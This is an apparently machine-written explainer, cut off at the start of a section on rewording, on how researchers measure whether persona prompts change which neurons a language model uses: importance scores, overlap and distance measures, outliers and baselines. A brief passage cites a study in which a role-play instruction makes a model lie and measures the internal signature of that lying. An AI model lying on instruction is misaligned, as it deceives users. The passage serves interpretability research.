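# Do different prompt contexts change which neurons a language model uses to answer the same question?

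## What does it mean for a model to use a neuron to answer a question?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. When someone asks it a question, the input usually includes other text too, such as an instruction, a few worked examples, a retrieved document, or a line like "You are a scientist". This other text is the prompt context, and a prompt context that tells the model to answer as a given kind of person is a persona prompt. Changing the prompt context can change the answer, sometimes from right to wrong. Anyone with a copy of the model can record every number it computes, so researchers can investigate whether its internal computations change too, and whether it now produces its answer with different internal units. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain models through their internal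 computations, has tools for this. But researchers mean several things when they write that a model "uses" a unit, and a result that holds in one sense can fail in another.

### One question, followed through the network

Take the unfinished sentence "The capital of Ireland is". The model first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every later component adds its output. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, then applies a stack of layers. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues set out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), each layer makes two additions to the stream (leaving out normalisation steps):

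$$\mathbf{x}^{\text{mid}} = \mathbf{x} + \text{Attention}(\mathbf{x}), \qquad \mathbf{x}^{\text{next}} = \mathbf{x}^{\text{mid}} + \text{FF}(\mathbf{x}^{\text{mid}})$$

The attention term comes from attention heads, which move information between token positions. At the token "is", a head computes a weight for every token up to and including "is". The weights sum to one, and the head adds a weighted average of information from those tokens to the stream at "is". A mask sets the weights on later tokens to zero. The other term, FF, comes from the feed-forward block (MLP), which processes each position separately.

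After the last layer, the model turns the vector at "is" into a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. If the model gets the answer right, "Dublin" has the highest probability.

A neuron is one unit in the hidden layer of a feed-forward block. It has two vectors of learned weights, $\mathbf{k}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$. The block multiplies the incoming vector with $\mathbf{k}_i$ and passes the result through a nonlinear function $f$, and the number that comes out is the neuron's activation at that token. The block then scales $\mathbf{v}_i$ by the activation and adds up the results over all its neurons:

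$$\text{FF}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i a_i \mathbf{v}_i, \qquad a_i = f(\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{k}_i)$$

The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) counts a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive. Many recent models have gated blocks, in which the activation is the product of two terms. In these models, a strongly negative activation also adds a substantial amount to the residual stream, so the sign is a less reliable indicator of whether the neuron contributes.

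Recalling a fact takes more than one of these components. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) describes three steps. Early feed-forward blocks add many attributes of the subject to the stream at the subject's last token, here "Ireland". Information about the relation, "capital", moves to the final token. Attention heads at the final token then typically extract the matching attribute from those accumulated at "Ireland". Some of the neurons that matter for "Dublin" may therefore act several tokens before the answer appears.

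### Why some change is certain

Most current models apply positional information inside the attention heads, so adding "You are a geographer." before the sentence doesn't change the vector for "is" at the bottom of the network. The first attention step does change it, because the heads at "is" now also attend to the persona's tokens. Since the attention weights sum to one, any weight on the persona reduces the weight on other tokens. The altered vector then enters the feed-forward block, where its product with each $\mathbf{k}_i$ changes, and so do the activations. The same happens at "Ireland", so in the next layer the heads at "is" also draw on an altered vector for "Ireland". If the persona came after the question, the mask would keep every activation at the question's tokens unchanged, and only those at later tokens would differ.

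In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, in a standard transformer with random initial weights and ordinary gradient training, two different prompts give different vectors at the last token with probability one. The squared distance between the two vectors is a real-analytic function of the weights, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Finding one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different vectors rules out the first case. They also proved that training does not move the weights into the measure-zero set. They then searched for collisions among 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last, while the threshold for a collision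 was 0.000001.

The theorem applies to the whole vector, so an individual neuron can still have the same activation in both runs, for instance if it is zero in both. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the result, under the same assumptions, to the model's output probabilities. Even finding that a persona changes those probabilities therefore tells us very little unless we also know the size of the change, what it is being compared with, and whether the model gave a different answer.

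### Memories and knowledge neurons

The idea that particular neurons hold particular facts goes back to a reading of the feed-forward formula. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the formula looks almost exactly like a lookup in a soft memory. In this reading, $\mathbf{k}_i$ is a key that matches some pattern in the input, and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the value that the block retrieves in proportion to the match. To check this, they sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer and collected the 25 text passages that activated each one most. Graduate students looked for patterns in these passages and found at least one for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. The patterns were mostly superficial in the lower layers, such as passages ending in the same word, and more often topics in the upper layers,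 such as television shows.

The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each $\mathbf{v}_i$ into a ranking of output tokens and checked whether the top token was the one that followed the passage that activated the neuron most strongly. The two tokens matched for up to 3.5 per cent of neurons in the upper layers, which is far above chance (0.0004 per cent) but much lower than we would expect if each neuron stored a separate fact. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the block's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every one of its neurons. The memory metaphor still holds, but the output is usually a blend of hundreds of entries.

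Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, went looking for the neurons behind single facts. Their model was BERT, an older transformer that fills in a blank using the text on both sides of it, and their questions were prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". For each neuron they asked how much it contributes to the probability $P$ of the correct answer. The method, integrated gradients, raises the neuron's activation gradually from zero to its normal value $\bar{w}_i$ and adds up how strongly the answer's probability responds along the way:

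$$\text{Attr}(w_i) = \bar{w}_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w}_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha$$

They approximated the integral with 20 steps. Because the formula changes only one neuron's value, the exact integral equals the answer's probability with the neuron at its normal value minus the answer's probability with the neuron at zero.

A neuron could score high on one prompt because of the syntax or a particular word, so Dai and colleagues wrote the question for each fact in several ways, about nine on average. For each wording, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the highest score. They then retained only the neurons that recurred in most of the wordings. They first required a neuron to recur in 70 per cent of the wordings, then adjusted this threshold until the average number of neurons for a relation was between two and five.

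This method found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, most of them in the top layers. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared almost none. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Editing the value vectors of about four neurons to replace one answer with another changed the model's prediction in 48.5 per cent of attempts and produced the intended answer in 34.4 per cent. The same edit to random neurons changed the prediction in 4.7 per cent of attempts and never produced the intended answer.

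These results made the idea famous, but two features of the procedure limit what they can show about prompt contexts. The number of neurons is small partly because the researchers set a small target. The filter also removes any neuron that matters under some wordings but not others, on the assumption that one fact has one set of neurons, which is what a study of rewording has to test.

### How far a single neuron is a sensible unit

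Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, it found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". Grammar was about as localised as facts were, and in the same top layers. Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also made "scattered" less likely, which is not plural but tends to occur beside plural nouns. Niu and colleagues concluded that such neurons hold patterns of which tokens occur together, and that "knowledge" is the wrong word for these patterns.

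The broader difficulty is that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 attempt to explain the neurons of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The explanations matched the behaviour of more than 1,000 neurons well but failed for the vast majority. Partly for this reason, much of the field moved to features, which are directions in activation space. A separately trained network called a sparse autoencoder extracts them from the model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the first extraction of features from models with billions of parameters to around mid-2024.

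Later results have been more favourable to neurons. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tested raw neurons and features on the same benchmark and found that their scores were in a similar range. For example, classifiers trained to detect a concept in Llama 3.1 8B were about 88 per cent accurate with either. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested the causal role of neurons by holding all but about 200 of them in the same model at their average activations. The remaining neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form in simple sentences. They counted a neuron separately at each token, so the set contains even fewer distinct neurons. For the question of which city is the capital of the state containing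 Dallas, their method identified 257 neurons, including groups that appear to represent Texas, capitals in general and Austin.

Neurons are practical to measure, but a single neuron is a poor unit of meaning on its own. Finding that two prompt contexts activate different neurons does not by itself show that the model used different knowledge.

### Active, contributing, decisive

A neuron can be active on an input, it can contribute to the output, and the answer can depend on it. As an invented example, suppose that after "The capital of Ireland is" the logit for "Dublin" is 3.0 higher than the logit for "Cork", and consider three neurons at the last token.

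| Neuron | Activation | Effect on Dublin's lead | Answer with the neuron at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-rhythm neuron | 6.0 | none | Dublin, ahead by 3.0 |
| Irish-places neuron | 0.9 | +1.0 | Dublin, ahead by 2.0 |
| Capital-city neuron | 2.0 | +3.5 | Cork, ahead by 0.5 |

The most active neuron here does not contribute to the answer, which is common. When Dai and colleagues selected neurons by activation instead of attribution score, suppressing those neurons lowered the correct answer's probability by only 1.5 per cent. The neurons were about equally active on sentences that stated the fact, sentences that only mentioned its subject, and random text. Zhang and colleagues treat activation size as a first screening that cannot show a neuron is necessary, since a later layer may cancel the neuron's output.

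A neuron can also contribute to an answer without the answer depending on it. If "Dublin" had a probability of 0.80, a 29 per cent fall would leave it at 0.57, still the model's top answer. When Niu and colleagues edited the grammar neurons, the probabilities changed clearly, but at most 5.2 per cent of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form flipped. Some attention heads also contribute without determining the answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes "relation heads" that raise the scores of many answers of the right kind, such as capitals, largely regardless of which country the question names. But sometimes a single neuron can change the answer. Arora and colleagues varied the activation of one "say a capital" neuron between zero and twice its normal value, and this was enough to switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of their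 50 questions.

Whether an answer depends on a neuron also varies with the prompt context. Suppose misleading text before the question cuts Dublin's lead to 0.6. The Irish-places neuron may have the same activation as before and make the same contribution of 1.0, but the answer now depends on it because that contribution exceeds the lead. Setting a neuron to zero can also fail to reveal that the model relies on it. If two neurons each supply enough support on their own, setting either to zero changes nothing, even though the model relies on the pair. Zero may also be an abnormal value for a neuron, which is one reason Arora and colleagues preferred to substitute the average.

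Three claims about how prompt context affects a neuron need different evidence. Recording activations is enough to show that a neuron's activity differs between two contexts. Showing that its contribution differs requires tracing what the neuron adds to the output in each context. Showing that this difference changes the answer requires an intervention, such as activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into the other.

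### What counts as the same question

Dai and colleagues describe a fact as a triplet, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). Two prompts ask the same question if they ask for the same missing member of the same triplet. Mentioning both Ireland and Dublin is not enough to express this fact. Its knowledge neurons had an average activation of 6.36 on a sentence calling Dublin the capital and largest city of Ireland, but only 1.27 on one calling Dublin perhaps the most iconic destination in Ireland.

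For a persona, an instruction or a set of examples, we can apply a stricter standard, in which the question's tokens stay identical and only the surrounding text varies. Rewording cannot meet this standard because it changes the tokens and keeps only the triplet fixed. Even with identical tokens, the context can change what is being asked. "Answer in Irish" changes the correct next token, and "Answer as a four-year-old would" arguably makes a wrong answer the right response. If the question follows a passage in which Ireland has moved its capital to Cork, it may be about the world or about the passage, and the model's answer "Cork" is wrong only if it is about the world.

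A persona placed before the question moves the question's tokens to later positions. Comparisons between prompts therefore have to match tokens by role rather than position, "is" with "is" and "Ireland" with "Ireland". Comparing only the last token before the answer will miss any change in what the early layers added at "Ireland", except for what the attention heads carried forward to that last token.

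## How is the difference between two prompt contexts measured?

Every measure of the difference between two prompt contexts compares two lists of numbers. Each list holds one value per neuron, recorded while the model handles the question in one of the contexts. A formula then reduces the two lists to a single number. Researchers have to choose what to record for each neuron, at which tokens to record it, and how to compare the lists. Different choices can reverse a result, such as which of two personas changes the model more.

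### How much a neuron adds

Activations are hard to compare across neurons, because a neuron with a long output vector $\mathbf{v}_k$ changes the residual stream more than one with a short output vector at the same activation. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, therefore scored each neuron by how much the output changes when the neuron is set to zero. For a feed-forward block this score, the neuron importance, has a simple form. The block's output is the sum of $a_i \mathbf{v}_i$ over its neurons, and setting neuron $k$ to zero removes only that neuron's term:

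$$I_k = \Big\| \sum_i a_i \mathbf{v}_i - \sum_{i \neq k} a_i \mathbf{v}_i \Big\| = \| a_k \mathbf{v}_k \| = |a_k| \, \|\mathbf{v}_k\|$$

A neuron's importance is its absolute activation times the length of its output weights. This formula also holds for gated blocks. One ordinary run of the model gives the importance of every neuron, without switching them off one at a time.

Since training has fixed the neuron's output vector $\mathbf{v}_k$, its importance can differ between two contexts only if its absolute activation differs. The change in importance is the change in absolute activation, weighted by the length of $\mathbf{v}_k$. Importance ignores the activation's sign, so if a neuron in a gated block goes from an activation of 2 to −2, its contribution to the stream reverses direction but its importance stays the same.

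Importance also leaves out which answer the neuron favours. Ignoring later layers and the final normalisation, neuron $k$ raises Dublin's lead over Cork by

$$a_k \, \mathbf{v}_k \cdot (\mathbf{u}_{\text{Dublin}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{Cork}})$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is the vector that the model multiplies with the final stream to get a token's logit. The size of this contribution can be at most $I_k$ times the length of $\mathbf{u}_{\text{Dublin}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{Cork}}$. A neuron with low importance therefore can't do much for either city directly, but a neuron with high importance may favour Dublin, favour Cork, or have no effect on the choice between them.

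Whether this is a serious defect depends on what the score is for. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) compared eight ways of finding the neurons behind a given answer in Llama-7B and GPT-2 Large, and found activation times weight length "not useful". It explains that neurons with large activations may support tokens that compete with the right one. The score that worked best was the increase in the answer's log-probability when the neuron's output is added. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) defends multiplying activation by weight length on the grounds that activation alone does not show how far a neuron changes the residual stream, weight length alone does not show whether the neuron responded, and a score that needs no target answer is easier to compare across languages and datasets.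 Both positions are reasonable, because the importance score is a good measure of how much the computation in a block changed but a poor measure of whether the change helped.

Scores based on the model's output can also lose the direction of a neuron's effect. *NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) scored neurons by how much removing each one changed the log-probabilities of a chosen set of words. It summed the absolute changes, so a neuron that suppresses the words can score as high as one that promotes them. The attribution score of Dai and colleagues keeps its sign, so it can distinguish the two.

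Zhao and colleagues checked their score by setting to zero the neurons whose importance exceeded a threshold on every document in a language, about 0.13 per cent of all neurons. In Vicuna, an open chat model, this reduced the average summarisation score over four languages from 26.6 to 0.37, while removing equally many random neurons left it at 26.7. So neurons with consistently high importance can be indispensable. But the model lost the ability to write meaningful text in those languages, so the result does not show that the score finds the neurons behind a particular answer. *CRANE* (2026) makes intervention part of its definition, counting a set of neurons as specific to a language only if disabling it harms that language disproportionately.

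### Five formulas

Let $I_k$ be the importance of neuron $k$ in the original context and $I'_k$ its importance in the new one. Most of what follows also works with raw activations in place of importances.

The Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_k (I_k - I'_k)^2}$$

*Exploring the Impact of Occupational Personas on Domain-Specific QA* (Kang, Yu and Kim, 2025) compares personas by the distance between their neuron activations. If every neuron becomes half as strong, this distance is large even though the mix of neurons is the same. It also has no upper limit and tends to grow with the number of neurons, so a distance of 2 in one model can't be compared with a distance of 2 in another.

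Cosine similarity removes the overall scale:

$$\cos = \frac{\sum_k I_k I'_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k I_k^2} \, \sqrt{\sum_k I'^2_k}}$$

The cosine similarity between two lists of neuron importances equals 1 whenever one list is a multiple of the other, so it doesn't show whether all the neurons became more or less important by the same factor. Importances are never negative, so the similarity can't fall below 0. Two lists that share a few strong neurons will score close to 1 even if the importances of the weaker neurons differ.

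Overlap requires a rule that selects some neurons in each context. If $S$ and $S'$ are the two selected sets, then

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|S \cap S'|}{|S \cup S'|}$$

This ratio is also known as the Jaccard index. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) used it in *Unnatural language processing* to compare human-written prompts with machine-generated nonsense strings that elicit the same facts. They selected a neuron if its activation was above zero for more than 20 per cent of the subjects inserted into the prompt. Overlap is easy to interpret, but all selected neurons count equally. A neuron that loses nine tenths of its strength but still passes the selection rule counts as unchanged, while one that drops from just above the cut-off to just below it counts as lost.

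A related measure is the share of neurons selected only in the new context:

$$p = \frac{|S' \setminus S|}{|S'|}$$

*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) reports $p$, the share of neurons selected under a demographic persona that were absent from the selection without one. This measure doesn't count neurons that dropped out of the selection. If the new context keeps half of the old neurons and adds none, $p$ is 0, even though the overlap is 1/2. When both sets have the same size, each measure can be calculated from the other, because the overlap equals $(1-p)/(1+p)$. A $p$ of 0.5 then corresponds to an overlap of 1/3, so readers need to check which measure a study reports before comparing numbers.

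Kang and colleagues also added up the importances of all neurons in a layer and took the logarithm of the ratio between the contexts:

$$r_\ell = \log \sum_{k \in \ell} I'_k - \log \sum_{k \in \ell} I_k$$

A positive log ratio means layer $\ell$ has more total importance than before, and a negative one means it has less. Comparing the ratios shows how the change varies across layers, but gains and losses within a layer cancel. If one neuron loses exactly as much importance as another in the same layer gains, the log ratio is 0. The total can also differ from the size of the layer's output, because vectors that point in opposite directions both add to the total but cancel in the stream.

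### Three neurons and two personas

The measures can disagree even for a layer with only three neurons, as an invented example shows. Without a persona, the neurons' importances are (4, 1, 0.5). Under persona A they are half as large, at (2, 0.5, 0.25). Under persona B they are (3.8, 0.2, 1.2). The strongest neuron barely changes, but the other two swap ranks.

For persona A, the squared differences are 4, 0.25 and 0.0625, and the square root of their sum is about 2.08. For persona B, they are 0.04, 0.64 and 0.49, which gives about 1.08. The two strongest neurons are 1 and 2 without a persona and under A, but 1 and 3 under B. Of the three neurons selected either without a persona or under B, only neuron 1 is selected in both cases.

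| Measure, relative to no persona | Persona A | Persona B | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 2.08 | 1.08 | A |
| Log ratio of total importance | −0.69 | −0.06 | A |
| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.97 | B |
| Overlap of the top two | 1 | 1/3 | B |
| Share of the top two that is new | 0 | 1/2 | B |

Persona A has scaled down the layer's activations, while persona B has changed which neurons are most active. Someone who asks whether a persona makes the model "use different neurons" probably means the second kind of change, which Euclidean distance can easily understate. These measurements are not enough to tell whether either persona changes the answer, because that depends on which answers the three output vectors make more likely and on how much more likely the top answer was than the next one.

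The result also depends on how many neurons are selected. With the top one or the top three instead of the top two, persona B has an overlap of 1, the same as persona A. A fixed threshold can give different results because, unlike a top-$k$ rule, it depends on overall strength. At a threshold of 0.4, both personas have an overlap of 2/3. At a threshold of 3, the original selection contains only neuron 1. That neuron is still selected under persona B, but no neurons are selected under persona A, so the overlap is 1 for B and 0 for A.

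Published studies use different rules to select neurons. Kamruzzaman and colleagues tried eight values of $k$ between 5 and 100 before choosing the top ten neurons per layer. Kervadec and colleagues select neurons whose output is above zero. This rule suits their OPT models, whose neurons output either zero or a positive number, better than it suits models with gated blocks. Overlap also depends on the layer. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) compared the 500 most active neurons for questions from different school and university subjects. Nearly all pairs of subjects had high overlap at layer 5. At layers 15 and 25, related subjects still overlapped, but unrelated ones overlapped much less. At layer 35, overlap was higher again for all pairs. A single figure for the whole network would hide this pattern. Studies should therefore report overlap at several values of $k$ and for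 each layer separately, because an effect found at one setting may not appear at others.

### Which tokens and which questions

A prompt of 60 tokens gives 60 activations for each neuron, and a study has to pick one or combine them. Many studies use the last prompt token, just before the answer begins, because, as *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) explains, the vector there can reflect the whole context but not yet anything the model has written. Averaging over all tokens instead picks up changes at earlier positions, such as those at "Ireland", but dilutes a change that occurs at only a few tokens.

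Neither using the last prompt token nor averaging over tokens is better in general. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that the overlap between prompts' activations at the last prompt token strongly predicted how similarly fine-tuning shifts a model's activations on training and evaluation prompts. *EPSVec* (2026), which uses average activations to steer a model towards writing text like that in a given dataset, got better or more stable results from averaging over tokens. In one setting with film reviews, averaging raised a score for resemblance to the real text from 66.5 to 72.3. If a finding about personas holds only at one position, that helps narrow down where the context has its effect.

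Kamruzzaman and colleagues recorded activations only at the answer tokens, because they wanted to know how a persona changes what the model generates. But if the model begins one answer with "As a scientist" and the other with "The capital", some of the difference in activations comes from the words themselves. One way to avoid this is to feed the model the same answer text in both contexts and record its activations on that text. The comparison then shows how the context changes the processing of a fixed answer, but not how the model came to write it.

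A vector at the last prompt token also reflects what the question is about, so *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* averages its similarity scores over many questions. It measures behaviour on a separate set of questions, because a link between similarity and behaviour could otherwise come from the content of shared questions.

The measured difference also depends on whether one averages before or after comparing the prompts. Suppose a persona raises a neuron's importance by 1 on half of the questions and lowers it by 1 on the other half. Averaging before comparing gives a difference of 0, while averaging the absolute differences on each question gives 1. Kamruzzaman and colleagues compared matched pairs before averaging. Kervadec and colleagues summarised each prompt over all its subjects before computing overlap. This is a sensible way to find which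 neurons a prompt generally activates, but it can hide changes that vary from fact to fact.

### A few enormous values

Some activations are so large that they alone can determine the measured difference between two contexts. In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found such outliers in a few early and late layers of LLaMA2-7B. They occur in a small, fixed set of neurons, mostly at the first token and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops, and can reach a thousand times the average activation. An and colleagues trace them to the attention mechanism, where they appear to help heads scale down their updates. The outliers have little to do with answering a particular question, such as what the capital of Ireland is.

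If the invented layer had a fourth neuron, with an importance of 1,000 without a persona, 999 under persona A and 990 under persona B, the Euclidean distance would be 2.3 for A and 10.1 for B. A fluctuation of 1 per cent in one neuron would thus reverse the ranking. Both cosine similarities would be above 0.99999. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) proves, for image models, that the cosine similarity of two vectors approaches 1 as an entry they share grows, whatever their other entries are. For example, if two vectors share an entry of 100, and the remaining parts each have length 1 and are unrelated to each other, their similarity is 0.9999.

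Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found in *All Bark and No Bite* that one to three dimensions out of hundreds often dominated the cosine similarity and Euclidean distance between the vectors that models such as BERT and GPT-2 compute for each token. These were not the dimensions that mattered most for the model's behaviour.

The problem persists in newer models, but its size varies. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that the largest values were around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the residual stream halfway through ten models and found that a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance. Leaving out the first token is worth doing but doesn't always work. It reduced that direction's share from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but left it at 99.7 per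 cent in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Using sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons does not avoid the difficulty. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders repeatedly on the same activations, changing only the random starting point, and ranked the features by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. In the five models with the strongest effect, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features, depending on the model, had no counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. The list of top features that a persona activates could therefore change considerably with another autoencoder. In the affected models, between 4 and 39.5 per cent of the top features recurred across runs. Removing the dominant direction from the activations before training the autoencoders raised this to between 73 and 99.5 per cent.

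Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardisation, which for neurons means subtracting each one's mean activation over many inputs and dividing by its standard deviation. This puts all neurons on the same scale, but it also gives a neuron that is rarely active the same weight as a very active one. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) discusses other options, including rank-based measures. It also cites an older argument for summing absolute differences instead of squared ones, because squaring lets a few large coordinates dominate the total. Computing two or three of these measures takes little time, and a persona effect that appears in only one of them may come from a few outliers.

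Differences in the last layer need especially careful interpretation. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that some dimensions there have extreme values on most inputs, and that the model uses them to predict frequent words. A context that makes the model more likely to start its answer with a common word could change these dimensions a lot without affecting which facts the model retrieves.

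### Longer prompts

Adding a persona makes the prompt longer, and several measures grow with length. When Zhao and colleagues apply their score to an input of $T$ tokens, they take the norm over all tokens together, which gives

$$I_k = \|\mathbf{v}_k\| \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_k(t)^2}$$

If a prompt doubles in length and a neuron's activations have the same typical size in both halves, the neuron's importance rises by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. If this happened to every neuron, the layer-wise log ratio would rise by 0.35 in every layer, even though the typical size of the activations had not changed. Euclidean distance would also grow, and more neurons would pass a fixed threshold. Cosine similarity and top-$k$ overlap would not change.

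Summing activations over tokens strengthens the effect of prompt length, because the sum can double when the length doubles. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared prompts with and without a reminder not to infer unsupported connections, and summed each feature's absolute activation over the tokens. They also tried averages, which is the right check, and report similar insights. Recording only the question's own tokens keeps the number of tokens constant, but their activations can still change because they attend to a longer text.

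Padding the shorter prompt with irrelevant text is a more direct control for length. *Rift* (2026) compared how Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct processes 20 geographical facts when a prompt asks for honest answers and when a role-play instruction makes it lie. The measure, a kind of rank computed from the vectors at all tokens, was 0.160 for the honest prompts and 0.238 for the lying prompts, which were longer. Padding the honest prompts with repetitions of "Note:" until the lengths matched raised their value to 0.179. Length therefore accounted for about a quarter of the gap, and the remaining gap appeared for all 20 facts.

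This control can't establish *Rift*'s claim that the remaining gap is due to deception, because a row of "Note:" tokens matches a role-play instruction only in length. The row contains no sentence, instruction or character to play. To isolate the effect of the content of "You are a scientist", a study would also need to test a sentence of the same form that should make no difference, such as "You are a person".

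### What a distance should be compared with

Since some internal change is certain, a distance needs a reference point, and chance is the easiest to calculate. If two random sets each contain a fraction $f$ of the neurons, their expected overlap is approximately

$$\frac{f}{2 - f}$$

The overlap expected by chance is about 0.05 for $f = 0.1$ and 1/3 for $f = 0.5$. Geva and colleagues found between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons active on a typical input, so an overlap of 1/3 between active neurons could be far above chance or exactly at chance. When the sets are small, even a low overlap can be well above chance. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) selected a set of neurons for each of several text generators that distinguish its text from human text. The sets for two generators had an average overlap of 0.073, compared with about 0.003 for random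 sets of the same size.

Chance is a low bar, however, because some neurons are active on almost any text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, offer a stricter reference that works for any similarity measure. They were comparing different models, but the method carries over. Take the activations for $n$ questions in two contexts and compute their similarity $s$. Then shuffle the questions in one context, so that the vector for Ireland is paired with the one for Peru, compute the similarity again, and repeat many times. The value that only, say, 5 per cent of the shuffles exceed becomes the threshold $\tau$. The calibrated score is 0 below the threshold, and above it

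$$s_{\text{cal}} = \frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau}$$

This removes the similarity that arises only because both sets of vectors come from prompts of a certain kind. It matters most for measures that compare the pattern of similarities among all questions, since these can give substantial similarity scores to unrelated data when the vectors have many more dimensions than there are questions. Measures based on nearest neighbours are less prone to this error. They find the $k$ other questions closest to each question in each context, then calculate what share of these neighbours the two contexts have in common. The share expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.10 for 10 neighbours among 100 questions. However, these measures cannot detect a persona's effect if it shifts the vectors of all questions by the same amount in the same direction, because every question keeps its neighbours.

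Gröger and colleagues also warn against reporting only the best layer. The largest of many noisy values is high even when there is no real effect, and it rises with the number of layers searched. The correction is to search the shuffled data in the same way and compare the two maximums, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) does. A study that tries ten personas on 32 layers and highlights the largest difference has made 320 comparisons and needs the same correction.

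These references show whether two contexts are more alike than unrelated data, which is almost certain when the question is the same. A paraphrase baseline, the activation distance that harmless rewording produces, is more useful. If "You are a scientist" moves the importances by 1.08 and rewording the instruction moves them by 1.0, little of the persona's effect is specific to personas. Kervadec and colleagues had a similar baseline. Two prompts of the same type for the same relation had an average overlap of 33 to 66 per cent, depending on the type and the model, which makes it easier to interpret the average overlap of 13 to 26 per cent between prompts of different types.

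Similar wording can also produce similar activations. "Scientist" and "scientific person" share most of their letters, so their activations may be close because some neurons respond to the word itself. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this for 46 tasks, which formed four groups according to which neurons they shared. The groups persisted after controlling for each of four measures of text similarity between the tasks' prompts. A persona study could apply the same check to its personas.

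Finally, the same prompt should be run more than once, because rounding can make activations differ between runs. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that this order can change with the number of requests a server processes together. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran models in 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size, always choosing the most probable token. Accuracy still varied between the settings, but much less with 32-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. At the prompt's tokens, rounding should shift activations only slightly. In the answer, it can change which of two almost equally probable words the model chooses. The model then continues from different text, and its later activations may have little in common with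 those of the first run.

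## Does rewording the question change the neurons?

Rewording a question, for example from "The capital of Ireland is" to "Ireland has its capital in", is about the mildest possible change to a prompt, so it can serve as a baseline for personas and other contexts. Published results on rewording range from almost no shared neurons to a stable shared core. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers selected the neurons.

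### The consistency score

Dai and colleagues kept only the neurons that recurred in most wordings of a fact, so their procedure could not show whether the neurons change with the wording. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, dropped that filter. They searched for knowledge neurons separately under each wording of a fact and checked how well the results agreed. Their questions came from ParaRel, a collection of fill-in-the-blank sentences with several wordings for each relation. After some exclusions, they had 27,610 facts from 36 relations, such as who makes a product or where a company has its headquarters. They tested GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b.

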